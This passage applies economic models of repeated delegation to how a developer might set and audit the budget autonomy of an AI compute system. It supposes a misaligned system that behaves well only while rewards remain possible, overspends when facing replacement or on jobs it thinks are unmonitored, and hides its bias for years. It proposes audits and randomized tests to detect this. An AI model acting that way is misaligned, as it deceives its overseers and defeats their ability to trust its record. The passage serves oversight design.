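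Autonomy can also serve as a reward. In *Repeated Delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2018), a principal relies on an agent to judge a stream of projects, and the agent wants to adopt all of them. In the published version (2020), the principal wants to adopt only good projects and decides in each period whether to freeze adoption or let the agent choose.

The agent passes up a bad project today only if it expects something in return, so the principal lets it adopt some bad projects later. For the compute system, this would mean tolerating some wasteful jobs next month because it turned down others this month. The principal cannot credibly promise such rewards forever, and in the best equilibria the agent eventually loses autonomy. Good conduct does not lead to steadily wider permissions here, because the agent's preferences never improve and it shows restraint only while the principal can reward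 it.

Li, Matouschek and Powell (2014) also describe a move from flexibility to rigidity. In their model, an owner benefits from delegating only if the employee chooses the owner's preferred project, but the owner can't see whether that project was available. Profits decline over time, and early chance events determine which rigid arrangement the firm ends up with. A developer faces the same danger if a few unlucky jobs in a system's first week lead to a tight limit that nobody later reviews.

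### Evidence that would separate the types

Competence is easier to establish than good preferences. In *Reputation in Relational Contracting*, a content provider of unknown type can publish stories that other outlets then check. A bad provider never gets a real story idea, and a story without one never succeeds, so one verified story rules out the bad type. But a misaligned compute system can set a correct budget whenever that suits it, so a correct budget shows only that the system can judge the job.

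To learn about a system's preferences, the developer needs cases in which a misaligned system would gain more by overspending now than by protecting its future. A version that knows the developer is about to replace it has little future to protect, so its last week of bills is worth auditing more closely than its first, unless it cares how the developer treats its successor. Jobs that the system had no reason to think anyone would inspect are also useful, because overspending on them would seem to carry little risk to its future, provided that the developer chooses which jobs to inspect after they are done.

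The developer can also reduce the reward for pretending by delaying it. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (2023) cites delayed responses as a general technique for dealing with strategic agents. Delay does little against a system that is willing to wait, but it matters more to one that values each month at 90% of the one before. If the developer waits six months before loosening the cap in response to a clean record, that system values the reward at 53% of what it would be worth immediately.

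An AI system's good conduct is much better evidence of what it will do next if the system cares only about its current job than if it also cares about later ones. Alonso and Matouschek note that a sufficiently patient agent advising a series of short-lived principals, such as a career civil servant serving successive governments, will report exactly what it knows, however much its preferences differ from theirs. An AI system that is patient in this way may behave well for years without revealing anything about its bias. A system that cares only about the current job in each session has no reason to build a reputation. The developer can test which case is closer to the truth by telling the system, in a random half of its sessions, that its spending record will decide its future budget. If the system spends less in those sessions, its clean record partly reflects the prospect of a reward, and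 the developer should set the cap based on the other sessions.
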